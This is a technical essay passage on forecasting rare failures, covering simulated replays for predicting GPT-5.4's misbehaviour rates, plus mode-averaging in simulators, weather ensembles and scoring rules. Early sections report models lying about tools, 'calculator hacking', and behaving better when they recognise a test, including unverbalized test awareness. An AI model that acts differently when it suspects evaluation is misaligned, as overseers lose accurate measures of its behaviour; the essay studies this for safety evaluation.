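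The first test was whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The rival method used challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold and both methods were available, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at 9 correct out of 10 against 7.

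Predicting the size of each rate was harder. A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the main hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9.

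Two categories show how good and how bad the forecasts could be:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied that the rate of calculator hacking would fall steeply from the previous model's, but it more than tripled.

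Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the simulated environment. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations and compared them with the originals. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any systematic difference had to come from the environment. They estimate that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error in any category from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. They suspect the cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected that mismatch.

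Coding agents are harder to simulate because they depend on files, networks and other programs. The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with a second language model simulating the tools' responses. They gave another language model one real and one simulated continuation to tell apart. At first it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

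This check can catch impossible continuations, but not the absence of possible ones that the simulator never produces. For example, every continuation might look real even if the simulated tools never failed. That would matter because unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, according to Williams and colleagues. Their simulator can reproduce failures from the original session, but this is less useful when the new model takes a very different path.

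### What an average rate hides

A misbehaviour rate is a legitimate mean because it gives a probability, like the share of years with a bank run. But it is also a weighted average over contexts, so it can hide misbehaviour concentrated in a few of them.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. If every user faced the same risk, a person who sent 50 messages would have about a 0.3% chance of receiving such a reply. If instead all these replies went to people in a mental health crisis, and those people sent one in every 1,000 messages, their risk would be 5.2% per reply and, if the replies were independent, about 93% over 50 messages. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the product is plainly unsafe for people in crisis.

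The overall rate can also change while the model stays the same. In the second case, the rate would double if the share of messages from people in crisis doubled. In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may account for some of this. Forecasts were also less accurate when the researchers replayed older conversations. They were off by an average factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ones.

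The ChatGPT simulation excluded conversations with file attachments, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, so it could not detect a failure confined to any of these. A simulation can also miss rare failures by chance. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting for the imbalance, which requires some idea of which conversations those are.

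### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Another possible hidden cause is whether the model classifies a conversation as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of replies when it classifies a conversation as a test and in 5% when it does not. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, the developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.15%. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, the rate after release will be 4.8%, about 32 times as high. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.15% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate after release.

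These behaviour rates are invented, but the recognition rates are realistic. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rate for replayed conversations was within 2.6 times the rate for real ones. This may be the method's greatest advantage, since it brings the hidden cause close to its natural frequency without anyone having to control it.

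Replayed conversations still carry traces of their origin. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models classify 746 records of tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Their judgements about real conversations depended partly on which model had written the assistant's side, and conversations with Claude models seemed the most natural to them. This effect persisted after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. A new model replying in an old model's conversation may therefore be in a slightly unnatural position.

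Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. In some cases, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models more often mentioned being tested, which inflated their measured safety. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that remarks about being tested have little effect on what reasoning models do. The effect probably differs between models and tests, so a developer would have to measure it for the model in question.

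Looking for remarks about being tested is a weak way to measure whether a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of this awareness. The internal signal was also only weakly correlated, at below 0.19, with which prompts led a model to mention a test.

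A model's behaviour can depend on the setting even when the model never mentions it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) more often in test-like settings. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a gap between test-like and ordinary settings remained, at 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that models can adapt to a setting without mentioning it, but not how common this is.

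According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### The random seed of training

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because a random seed determines details such as the network's initial weights. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that on some artificial tasks, different seeds produce two groups of results, successes and failures. The average over seeds can therefore describe a model that no run produces. An ability that seems to appear suddenly as models grow may reflect a gradual rise in the share of successful runs.

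The robot experiments contain a likely example. On a simulated task with four routes, one type of policy averaged 67% over three training runs for success rate, for the share of routes it covered and for how evenly it used them. Two nearly perfect runs and one total failure would produce these figures, and Datres and colleagues report a complete collapse on this task. If that is what happened, no run had a success rate near 67%.

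The seed is a hidden cause only when the evidence comes from a different training run than the model that developers will release, such as a smaller version of the model or a simulator that they have since retrained. Reporting the results of several runs separately would reveal whether some seeds succeed and others fail, but three runs may not be enough. If one seed in ten produces a failure, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

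## Forecasting methods that represent several outcomes

A simulator can avoid predicting an average that matches no real outcome by returning a distribution or a set of outcomes instead of a single prediction. Four families of learned models do this. They all take the simulator's observations as input, such as camera images of a car approaching the fork, but they differ in their training objectives and outputs.

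| Method | What training rewards | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | High probability for the recorded outcome | A few weighted peaks | Too few peaks for the real outcomes |
| Several-guess network | A small error in the best of several guesses | A fixed number of guesses | Missing or misleading probabilities |
| Token model | High probability for the recorded next token | Tokens drawn at random, one at a time | Too much probability on common behaviour |
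| Diffusion or flow matching | Accurate removal of noise | One random outcome per run | Outcomes that fall between modes |

### Mixture density networks

The mixture density network, which Bishop used for the robot arm, returns a formula for the whole distribution. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, write it as a sum of *K* normal curves:

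$$p_\theta(y \mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y \mid \mu_k(x),\Sigma_k(x)\big)$$

For each input *x*, the network outputs the centre μ, the spread Σ and the weight α of every curve. The weights add up to one. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the forecast gives high probability to the outcomes in the data:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

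Suppose real headings at the fork vary around each 20-degree turn with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A single normal curve with the right mean and variance would be centred on the divider. A forecast with two peaks has about eight times the single curve's density at the centre of either turn, so training favours the two peaks. The logarithmic score also discourages mode dropping, because a forecast that left out right turns would score very badly whenever a driver turned right.

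The developer has to choose the number of peaks. If the road has three branches and the network has only two peaks, one peak has to cover two branches, and its centre can fall between them.

Guilhoto and colleagues tested the method on a system with a hidden cause, *r*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r+x^2$$

*x* can settle at a fixed value if *r* is negative, but grows without limit if *r* is positive. The networks received only the starting value of *x*, not *r*. One trained on squared error predicted an average of the settling and growing paths, while a mixture density network and a flow-matching model both represented the separate outcomes. With only 50 training examples, the mixture density network had a negative log-likelihood of 85.6, compared with 691.2 for the flow-matching model (lower is better). With 10,000 examples, the two performed about equally well.

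This advantage matters for rare events because there are few recordings of them. But the comparison used problems with a few numbers to predict and a few distinct outcomes. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and Guilhoto and colleagues acknowledge that scaling mixtures to such outputs is an open problem.

### Several-guess networks

A several-guess network returns *K* predictions, and training counts only the error of the closest one:

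$$\min_k\,(y-a_k)^2$$

Each guess therefore moves to the mean of the outcomes nearest to it. With two guesses, a simulator of the fork can learn one path for each branch. But the loss counts only the closest guess, so a network can also output an impossible guess without raising the loss.

The guesses do not show how likely each outcome is. For the bank that loses about 4% of its deposits in a calm year and 60% in a run, two guesses would be 4% and 60%, although calm years are nine times as common. A third guess would split the runs in two, because their losses vary more. This lowers the expected squared error by 1.59, compared with 0.57 for splitting the calm years. The guesses would then be about 4%, 56% and 64%, and anyone who treated them as equally likely would put the chance of a run at two in three.

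Developers can add an output that estimates the probability of each guess. *Deterministic Mode Proposals* (2026) uses a network that proposes several ways to outline an object in an ambiguous image, but it takes their probabilities from a separate flow-matching model. The paper notes that estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling would require many samples to find the rare modes, and a way to group the results.

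### Models that sample tokens

A token model draws each output from a fixed list of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and short pieces of movement in many traffic simulators. At the fork, the model can give "bear left" and "bear right" a probability of one half each, and each draw will be one of the two rather than a blend.

*Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) explains that traffic simulators using a list of movement tokens usually take them from recorded driving, so each movement is realistic for a car, cyclist or pedestrian. But the simulator has to replace any movement missing from the list with the nearest token, which removes fine variation.

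Training rewards a model for predicting the true probabilities, but a real network may not learn them. In *Semantic Flow Regularization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to answer in nine personal styles, but changing the style often changed only the greeting. They attribute this to a network of limited size sharing its internal representations between styles, which favours continuations that suit all of them. An extra training objective reduced the overlap in wording between styles only from 0.452 to 0.418, on a scale where identical answers score 1.

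### Diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Flow matching is a close relative with simpler mathematics. Training takes a recorded outcome *x*₁ and some random noise *x*₀, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

$$x_\lambda=(1-\lambda)x_0+\lambda x_1$$

The network receives this point, the progress λ and whatever the simulator observes. It has to predict the direction of the line, *x*₁ − *x*₀, and training minimises the squared error. The best prediction is therefore a mean once again:

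$$v^*(x,\lambda)=E[x_1-x_0 \mid x_\lambda=x]$$

Peng and colleagues prove that following these mean directions from random noise reproduces the full distribution, including all its modes, rather than averaging them. If every path starts from the same fixed point instead, the method reduces to ordinary regression and returns the conditional mean.

Random noise helps because each mean depends on the current position, which is a clue to the outcome, much as an indicator light is a clue to a driver's destination. Suppose the real headings are exactly 20 degrees left or right, equally often, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. For a point at heading *x*, measured in degrees to the right, the mean destination is

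$$m(x,\lambda)=20\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda x}{20(1-\lambda)^2}\right)$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For a point 2 degrees to the right of centre, the formula gives:

| Progress (λ) | Chance that the outcome is a right turn | Mean destination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Straight ahead |
| 0.5 | 60% | 3.9 degrees right |
| 0.8 | 98% | 19.3 degrees right |
| 0.9 | Over 99.99% | 20 degrees right |

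At the start, every sample heads for the divider. As the noise shrinks, a small offset to one side becomes strong evidence of the outcome, and the mean moves to a real turn. Each sample ends as a turn toward the side of centre where it started. Half of the starting noise falls on each side, so both turns occur equally often. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes this as breaking a difficult sampling task into a sequence of simple denoising tasks.

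The number of steps is crucial. In a single step, every sample jumps to the mean destination at λ = 0, which is straight ahead. Even with a perfect network, the share of samples that end within 10 degrees of straight ahead depends on how many equal steps the simulator takes:

| Steps | Samples within 10 degrees of straight ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.06% |

*Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) points out that where paths to different modes cross, the mean direction can point into the gap between them, even in a perfectly trained model. Later directions correct for this when the steps are very small. A developer who cuts the number of steps to save time, without retraining the network to take larger ones, can therefore bring back averages that match no real outcome.

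### Diffusion samples between the modes

Near the end of the process, the correct direction changes abruptly at the centre line. At λ = 0.9 in the fork example, the mean destination switches from almost fully left to almost fully right within about a degree. Neural networks tend to learn a smoother change, which leaves some samples in the gap between left and right.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. When they drew 100 million samples from it, some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. This happened less often with more training data, more steps or a wider gap between clusters. In two dimensions, it happened only between neighbouring clusters. The same fault may explain why image generators draw hands with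 extra fingers.

They also found that when a sample was going to end in a gap, the model's prediction of the final result usually fluctuated a lot during the last steps. Filtering on this fluctuation removed over 95% of the impossible samples in artificial datasets and kept 96% of the valid ones.

Later work supports the explanation. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) made a network smoother, and it generated impossible samples more often. Training it to be less smooth cut the share of malformed hands from 11% to 5%. In a harder test, the share of generated chess positions that broke the rules fell only from 71% to 56%.

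Removing all the smoothing may not be desirable. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies the hypothesis that smoothing is also what allows diffusion models to produce new examples instead of copying their training data. A simulator needs to interpolate between two recorded left turns but not between a left turn and a right turn.

A sample that enters a gap between modes is unlikely to leave it. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (2026) started a diffusion model from points halfway between two modes, and the samples rarely reached either mode.

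A remedy can also cause mode dropping. Bhosale and colleagues compared their method with one that steers each sample towards a chosen category. On a large set of photographs, the steered images were more often realistic (0.75 against 0.68, where 1 is best) but covered much less of the variety in the real photographs (0.23 against 0.51).

### Realism at the expense of diversity

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a standard benchmark for traffic simulators, scores realism by comparing simulated traffic with the one future recorded in each scene. A simulator therefore gets no credit for a plausible turn that the recorded driver did not take.

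Hwang and colleagues added a measure of diversity, the average distance between rollouts of the same scene. They compared SMART, a token model, with four simulators that other researchers made by training it further. They also tested their own flow-matching simulator, Flow-ERD.

| Simulator | Realism | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 0.1655 |
| SMART with CAT-K training | 0.7842 | 0.1491 |
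| SMART with RoaD training | 0.7847 | 0.1585 |
| SMART with RLFTSim training | 0.7848 | 0.1510 |
| SMART with DecompGAIL training | 0.7854 | 0.1420 |
| Flow-ERD before further training | 0.7836 | 0.1858 |
| Flow-ERD trained for realism | 0.7876 | 0.1684 |
| Flow-ERD trained for realism and diversity | 0.7869 | 0.1828 |

Every method of further training raised realism and lowered diversity. Flow-ERD probably lost diversity because its objective is a backward divergence, which does little to prevent mode dropping. Adding a reward for diversity recovered most of the loss but slightly reduced realism. In one scene, SMART nearly always sent the car straight ahead, while the final version of Flow-ERD also produced rare U-turns.

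Errors can also increase diversity. A version of the simulator that let cars slide sideways had the highest diversity, 0.2046. Hwang and colleagues therefore repeated their measurement without vehicles that crashed or left the road, and most of the gain from the variety reward remained. The diversity measure does not show whether U-turns are as common in the simulator as in real traffic.

### From blurred weather forecasts to ensembles

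Weather forecasters have made the most progress with these methods, partly because they can check their forecasts against the weather every day. The first modern learned weather models each returned a single forecast. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that training on squared error made these forecasts too smooth. If a storm may hit either of two towns, the forecast that minimises expected squared error shows a weaker storm over both towns.

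Forecasters already had a remedy for their physics-based models. Since 1992 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run ensembles, which repeat a forecast many times with small changes to the starting conditions. Developers of learned models now produce ensembles too. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion. ECMWF trained its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule. For two forecasts *x*₁ and *x*₂ and an actual outcome *y*, an estimate of the score is

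$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

Lower scores are better. The first part rewards forecasts close to the outcome, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from each other. At the fork, two forecasts of straight ahead always score 20. A model that draws left or right at random for each forecast averages 20 on the first part, and subtracting its average of 10 on the second gives a score of 10.

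*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model trained with the same score. Training scores each location separately, so the objective doesn't require the forecasts for neighbouring towns to be compatible. FGN's forecasts are still coherent across regions, probably because each step applies one set of 32 random numbers to the whole globe. FGN outperformed GenCast on a wide range of measures and produced forecasts eight times as fast.

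AIFS ENS has run alongside ECMWF's physics-based ensemble since July 2025. Lang and Magnusson report that its forecasts are up to 25% better than the physics-based system's for conditions higher in the atmosphere, but worse for wind speed 10 metres above the ground. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, confirmed this weakness at 9,246 weather stations. The physics-based ensemble predicted wind speed substantially better at every range from 1 to 15 days, although statistical corrections closed much of the gap. The first version of AIFS ENS also spread its forecasts too widely for many conditions higher in the atmosphere, the opposite of variance collapse.

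According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the current version went into service on 12 May 2026 and produces a set of 51 15-day forecasts four times a day. ECMWF had to adapt it to a new version of the weather analysis from which its forecasts start. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new analysis raised the old model's errors in near-ground temperature by up to 20%. A developer who updates a simulator's inputs may therefore have to repeat the tests behind a safety case, even if the simulator itself is unchanged. In December 2026 ECMWF announced *AIFS-SUBS*, which makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

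A model that gives only one forecast can also produce an ensemble if its weights are changed slightly at random. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) found that, ten days ahead, a single-forecast version of AIFS modified in this way trailed AIFS ENS by only 0.036 on a skill score where 1 is perfect. It lagged mainly in the spread of its forecasts and in how well they combined different quantities, both of which matter for rare combinations of events.

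### Storms whose paths split

Even a good ensemble can miss a mode. In *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,179 storms from 2011 to 2025 and found 61 whose forecast tracks clearly split into separate branches. In four other cases, the ensemble missed an entire branch.

Typhoon Khanun in 2023 was the starkest example.

Until 29 July, every member of ECMWF's ensemble predicted that the storm would go to China. On 30 July, a second group of predicted tracks appeared, heading towards Japan, and the storm went that way. Zou and colleagues report the same kind of failure in WeatherNext 3, a recent learned model from Google DeepMind.

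Adding forecasts to an ensemble makes it more likely to include a rare branch, but only if the model gives that branch some probability. An ensemble of 51 independent forecasts has a 60% chance of missing a branch with a 1% probability.

Zou and colleagues instead looked for the line in the surrounding winds that separates one possible path from another. Imaginary storms that started 50 km apart, on either side of such a line in the winds that steered Khanun, ended up about 1,000 km apart five days later, some in China and some heading for Japan. The line was present in the forecast of 27 July, three days before the ensemble showed a second branch. Forecasters would also need to know how often such lines lie near storms whose paths do not split before using them as warnings. The lines give no probability for either branch.

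A developer could search a traffic simulator in a similar way, by looking for small changes to a scene that lead to very different outcomes and then starting rollouts from both the original and the changed scene.

### Keeping the hidden cause fixed in a rollout

FGN builds a 15-day forecast from 60 six-hour steps and draws new random numbers for each step. This suits weather, because small disturbances keep changing and the simulated weather map carries forward the effects of earlier ones. However, a driver's destination has to stay fixed from step to step, and so does the oncoming driver's intention to yield or not.

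Suppose a driver reaches the final heading in 20 steps, turning one degree at each. If the simulator draws the destination once, every car ends 20 degrees to the left or right. If it draws a new destination at each step, the left and right turns mostly cancel out. The average final heading is then straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 4.5 degrees, and only about one car in 500,000 ends 20 degrees to either side. Over *n* steps, the spread is proportional to *n* when a cause such as the destination is drawn once, but to √*n* when it is redrawn at each step.

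A simulator does not always need a separate variable for the destination. The probability of a whole path is a product of step-by-step probabilities, each conditional on everything that came before:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

If the first movement is to the left, an ideal model gives another left movement a probability near 100%, so the rollout keeps heading for the same destination. This fails if the model has a short memory or does not learn to use the earlier movements. Flow-ERD plans two seconds of movement, carries out half a second and then plans again, so it makes 16 plans in an eight-second rollout. Any intention that the recent movements do not reveal could change from one plan to the next.

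Guilhoto and colleagues showed that memory helps in forecasting the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose chaotic path switches between two loops. Given noisy observations, a network trained on squared error drifted away from the true pattern. A mixture density network reduced the distance to the true pattern from 0.0225 to 0.0008. Adding memory halved the distance to 0.0004, and only this version reproduced both loops without distortion.

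### When a simulator's own actions count as evidence

Using the history can cause a different error if something else has already determined the hidden cause. Suppose a parked truck blocks the view of a side road. Human drivers can lean forward to see past it, and they pull out only if the road is clear, which it is 80% of the time. The simulator's camera cannot see past the truck.

A simulated driver trained on these recordings pulls out 80% of the time, whether or not the road is clear. Once it has pulled out, its history looks like that of a human who checked the road first, so the model predicts that it will accelerate. If the simulation sets the traffic independently of the driver's choice, the simulated driver pulls into a blocked road in 16% of approaches, which the real drivers never do.

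Ortega and colleagues described this problem in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021) and called the resulting mistakes delusions. Their remedy is to treat a model's own actions as interventions, which can change the future but are not evidence about what was already true. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an action imposed from outside, the two probabilities are

$$P(\text{clear}\mid\text{pull out})=1 \qquad P(\text{clear}\mid do(\text{pull out}))=0.8$$

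The same confusion can hide a dangerous fault when a learned simulator generates the traffic as well. Suppose a company tests a planner that always pulls out without checking. In the recordings, the road was clear every time a car pulled out, so the simulator generates a clear road whenever the planner pulls out. The planner passes every test, but in reality it would pull into a blocked road 20% of the time.

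To prevent this, the simulator can set whether the road is clear before the planner acts, and not change it afterward. Developers can also add recordings in which the choice to pull out did not depend on the hidden traffic, for example from a closed test track.

A model can still use an agent's past actions as evidence of their hidden cause when nothing else in the simulation determines that cause. If a simulated driver at the fork starts to turn left, the model can safely continue as if the driver lives on the left, because nothing else in the simulation contradicts that.

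### Combining simulators

Developers often combine several simulators to reduce the effect of any one simulator's mistakes. Guilhoto and colleagues note that ensembles of simulators trained on squared error still concentrate around the conditional mean, so combining them does not restore the missing modes. Simulators that are each accurate about one group of outcomes can also produce an impossible forecast when combined in the wrong way.

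Suppose one simulator's forecast is a normal curve centred on 0 and another's is centred on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the probabilities gives

$$p(y)=\tfrac12\mathcal N(y\mid0,1)+\tfrac12\mathcal N(y\mid10,1)$$

This forecast keeps both peaks. The alternative is to average the quantiles, for example by taking the midpoint of the two medians, then of the two 90th percentiles, and so on. If Φ⁻¹(*u*) is the quantile of a standard normal curve at probability *u*, the result is

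$$Q(u)=\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(u)+\tfrac12\big(10+\Phi^{-1}(u)\big)=5+\Phi^{-1}(u)$$

This is a normal curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Peaks | Standard deviation | Chance of an outcome between 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 0 and 10 | 5.1 | 0.13% |
| Averaging quantiles | 5 | 1 | 95% |

When two simulators give confident but different forecasts, averaging their quantiles produces a confident forecast of an outcome to which both assign almost no probability. Averaging can still be the better choice when the forecasts differ because of measurement errors. If two badly calibrated instruments measure the same temperature, the truth may well lie between their readings. But if the forecasts differ because the simulators were trained on different groups of drivers, the combined forecast should keep both peaks.

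Alet and colleagues in effect average probabilities. They trained four versions of FGN, and each version produced 14 of the 56 forecasts in an ensemble, running every step of its own forecasts. Switching between simulators during a rollout could blend their behaviour, just as redrawing a driver's destination does.

Even when an ensemble of forecasts correctly shows two separate likely outcomes, a statistical correction can merge them into one. One method that Kocsis and Baran tested replaces 50 wind forecasts with a single-peaked curve whose centre and width depend only on the forecasts' mean and variance. It beat a more flexible method on most measures. But if a storm might hit or miss a town, half of the forecasts might give winds of 5 metres per second and the other half 25. A curve based on their mean of 15 can make moderate wind look most likely, even though none of the 50 forecasts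 predicted it.

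## Scoring forecasts and finding missing outcomes

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome that followed. Some rules penalize a forecast very little for missing a peak in the distribution of outcomes, so a single-peaked wind forecast can beat a more flexible one on most measures. Developers use these scores to train, tune and choose simulators, so a safety case has to state which rule they used and what it rewards.

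### What a proper score rewards

Suppose a regulator scores each bank's forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, then averages the scores over the years, and higher scores are better. A forecaster who believes that a run has a 10% chance, and reports this, expects a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the same forecaster instead reports that runs never happen, the expected score is 0.90, so the rule rewards leaving out the run.

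A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. With low scores best, a rule *S* is proper if, for every forecast *F*,

$$E_{Y\sim G}[S(G,Y)] \leq E_{Y\sim G}[S(F,Y)]$$

Here *G* is the distribution that the outcomes follow, so no forecast has a better expected score than *G* itself. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) calls such rules critical for ranking forecasts, because they compel forecasters to report what they believe.

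A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. Squared error is proper but not strictly proper. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it elicits only the conditional mean. Every forecast with a mean loss of 9.6% of deposits gets the same squared error, whether or not it includes a run. A developer who selects simulators by squared error therefore has no reason to prefer one that includes both possible outcomes, a run and no run.

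### Scoring the deposit forecasts

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome *y*:

$$\text{LogS}(F,y) = -\log f(y)$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on which ECMWF trained its learned ensemble, uses distances instead. If *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\leq z\}\big)^2dz$$

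In the integral, *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than *z*, and the other term jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. Both rules are strictly proper under mild conditions.

For the bank with calm years around 4% and runs around 60%, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Calm years only | 6.1 | 159.4 |
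| Normal curve with the right mean and variance | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| The mean, 9.6%, alone | 10.1 | Infinite |

The true distribution's expected CRPS is half the average distance between two draws from it. In 18% of pairs, one draw is calm and the other is a run, and the two are about 56 points apart. These pairs contribute 10.08 to the average distance of 11.05, half of which is 5.53. For the calm-only forecast, a draw lies on average 6.62 points from the actual loss. Half the average distance between two calm draws is 0.56, and subtracting it gives an expected score of 6.05. The mean alone misses by 5.6 points in calm years and 50.4 in runs, or 10.08 on average.

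Leaving out the run worsens the CRPS by about half a point and the logarithmic score by more than 157 units. The two rules also give opposite rankings of a forecast that omits the run and a normal curve that puts much of its probability where no outcomes occur.

The difference comes from how each rule treats a small probability. The expected cost of a wrong forecast *F* under CRPS is

$$\int\big(F(z)-G(z)\big)^2dz$$

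Between the two groups, the calm-only forecast has reached 100% while the truth stands at 90%. Squaring this gap of 0.1 gives 0.01, which over an effective width of about 53 points produces a penalty of 0.53. The penalty shrinks with the square of the run's probability. If runs came once in 100 years, the penalty for omitting them would be only 0.005, about half a percent of the total score. Such a small penalty is a serious weakness in a safety case, which is usually about outcomes at least that rare.

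The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast's density at the actual outcome. A loss of 60% is 56 standard deviations above the centre of the calm forecast, so a single run adds a penalty of about 1,568 units (half the square of 56). Even if runs happened only once in 100 years, omitting them from the forecast would raise the expected penalty by about 16 units.

That penalty depends heavily on the forecast's tails, though. Suppose a developer gives the calm forecast 99% of the weight and spreads the other 1% evenly over losses from 0 to 100%. The new forecast gives runs a probability of only about 0.3%, a thirtieth of the true probability, but its expected score is 2.2, close to the ideal 1.9. A developer can therefore get a good logarithmic score by adding a little probability everywhere, whether or not the simulator produces runs.

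The logarithmic score also needs a density, but *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) points out that sophisticated models often have no explicit formula for one. Developers can instead estimate CRPS directly from rollouts.

Neither rule can detect the omission if the test data contain no run. In calm years, the calm-only forecast scores better than the true distribution under both rules because it assigns no probability to runs. Five years of records have a 59% chance of containing no run, and a developer with such a record would choose the wrong simulator. A proper score favours the true distribution only on average over all possible outcomes.

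### Outcomes that happen together

CRPS scores one quantity at a time, so it cannot distinguish banks that fail together from banks that fail separately. The energy score extends it to several quantities by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between vectors, as in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020):

$$\text{ES}(F,y)=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

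Suppose the depositors of two banks hear the same rumour, so both banks suffer a run in one year out of ten and otherwise neither does. This example ignores the small spread within calm years and within runs. A simulator that draws a separate rumour for each bank produces a double run in only one year out of 100. Its forecasts for each bank alone are perfect, so CRPS does not detect the error. The energy score does, with an expected value of 7.7 for the simulator against 7.1 for the true joint distribution.

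The energy score detects the error, but a tenfold mistake about the worst outcome raises it by only about 7%. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that earlier researchers also found the score insensitive to errors in how quantities depend on one another. The logarithmic score roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.65, when applied to the four combinations of calm and run. A developer who cares about joint failures can also score them directly by treating "both banks fail" as a yes-or-no event.

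### Best-of-several trajectory error

Researchers who predict the paths of cars and pedestrians usually measure average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions. With one prediction per vehicle, this favours a compromise path or the commonest one. They therefore often let a model make several predictions and count only the best:

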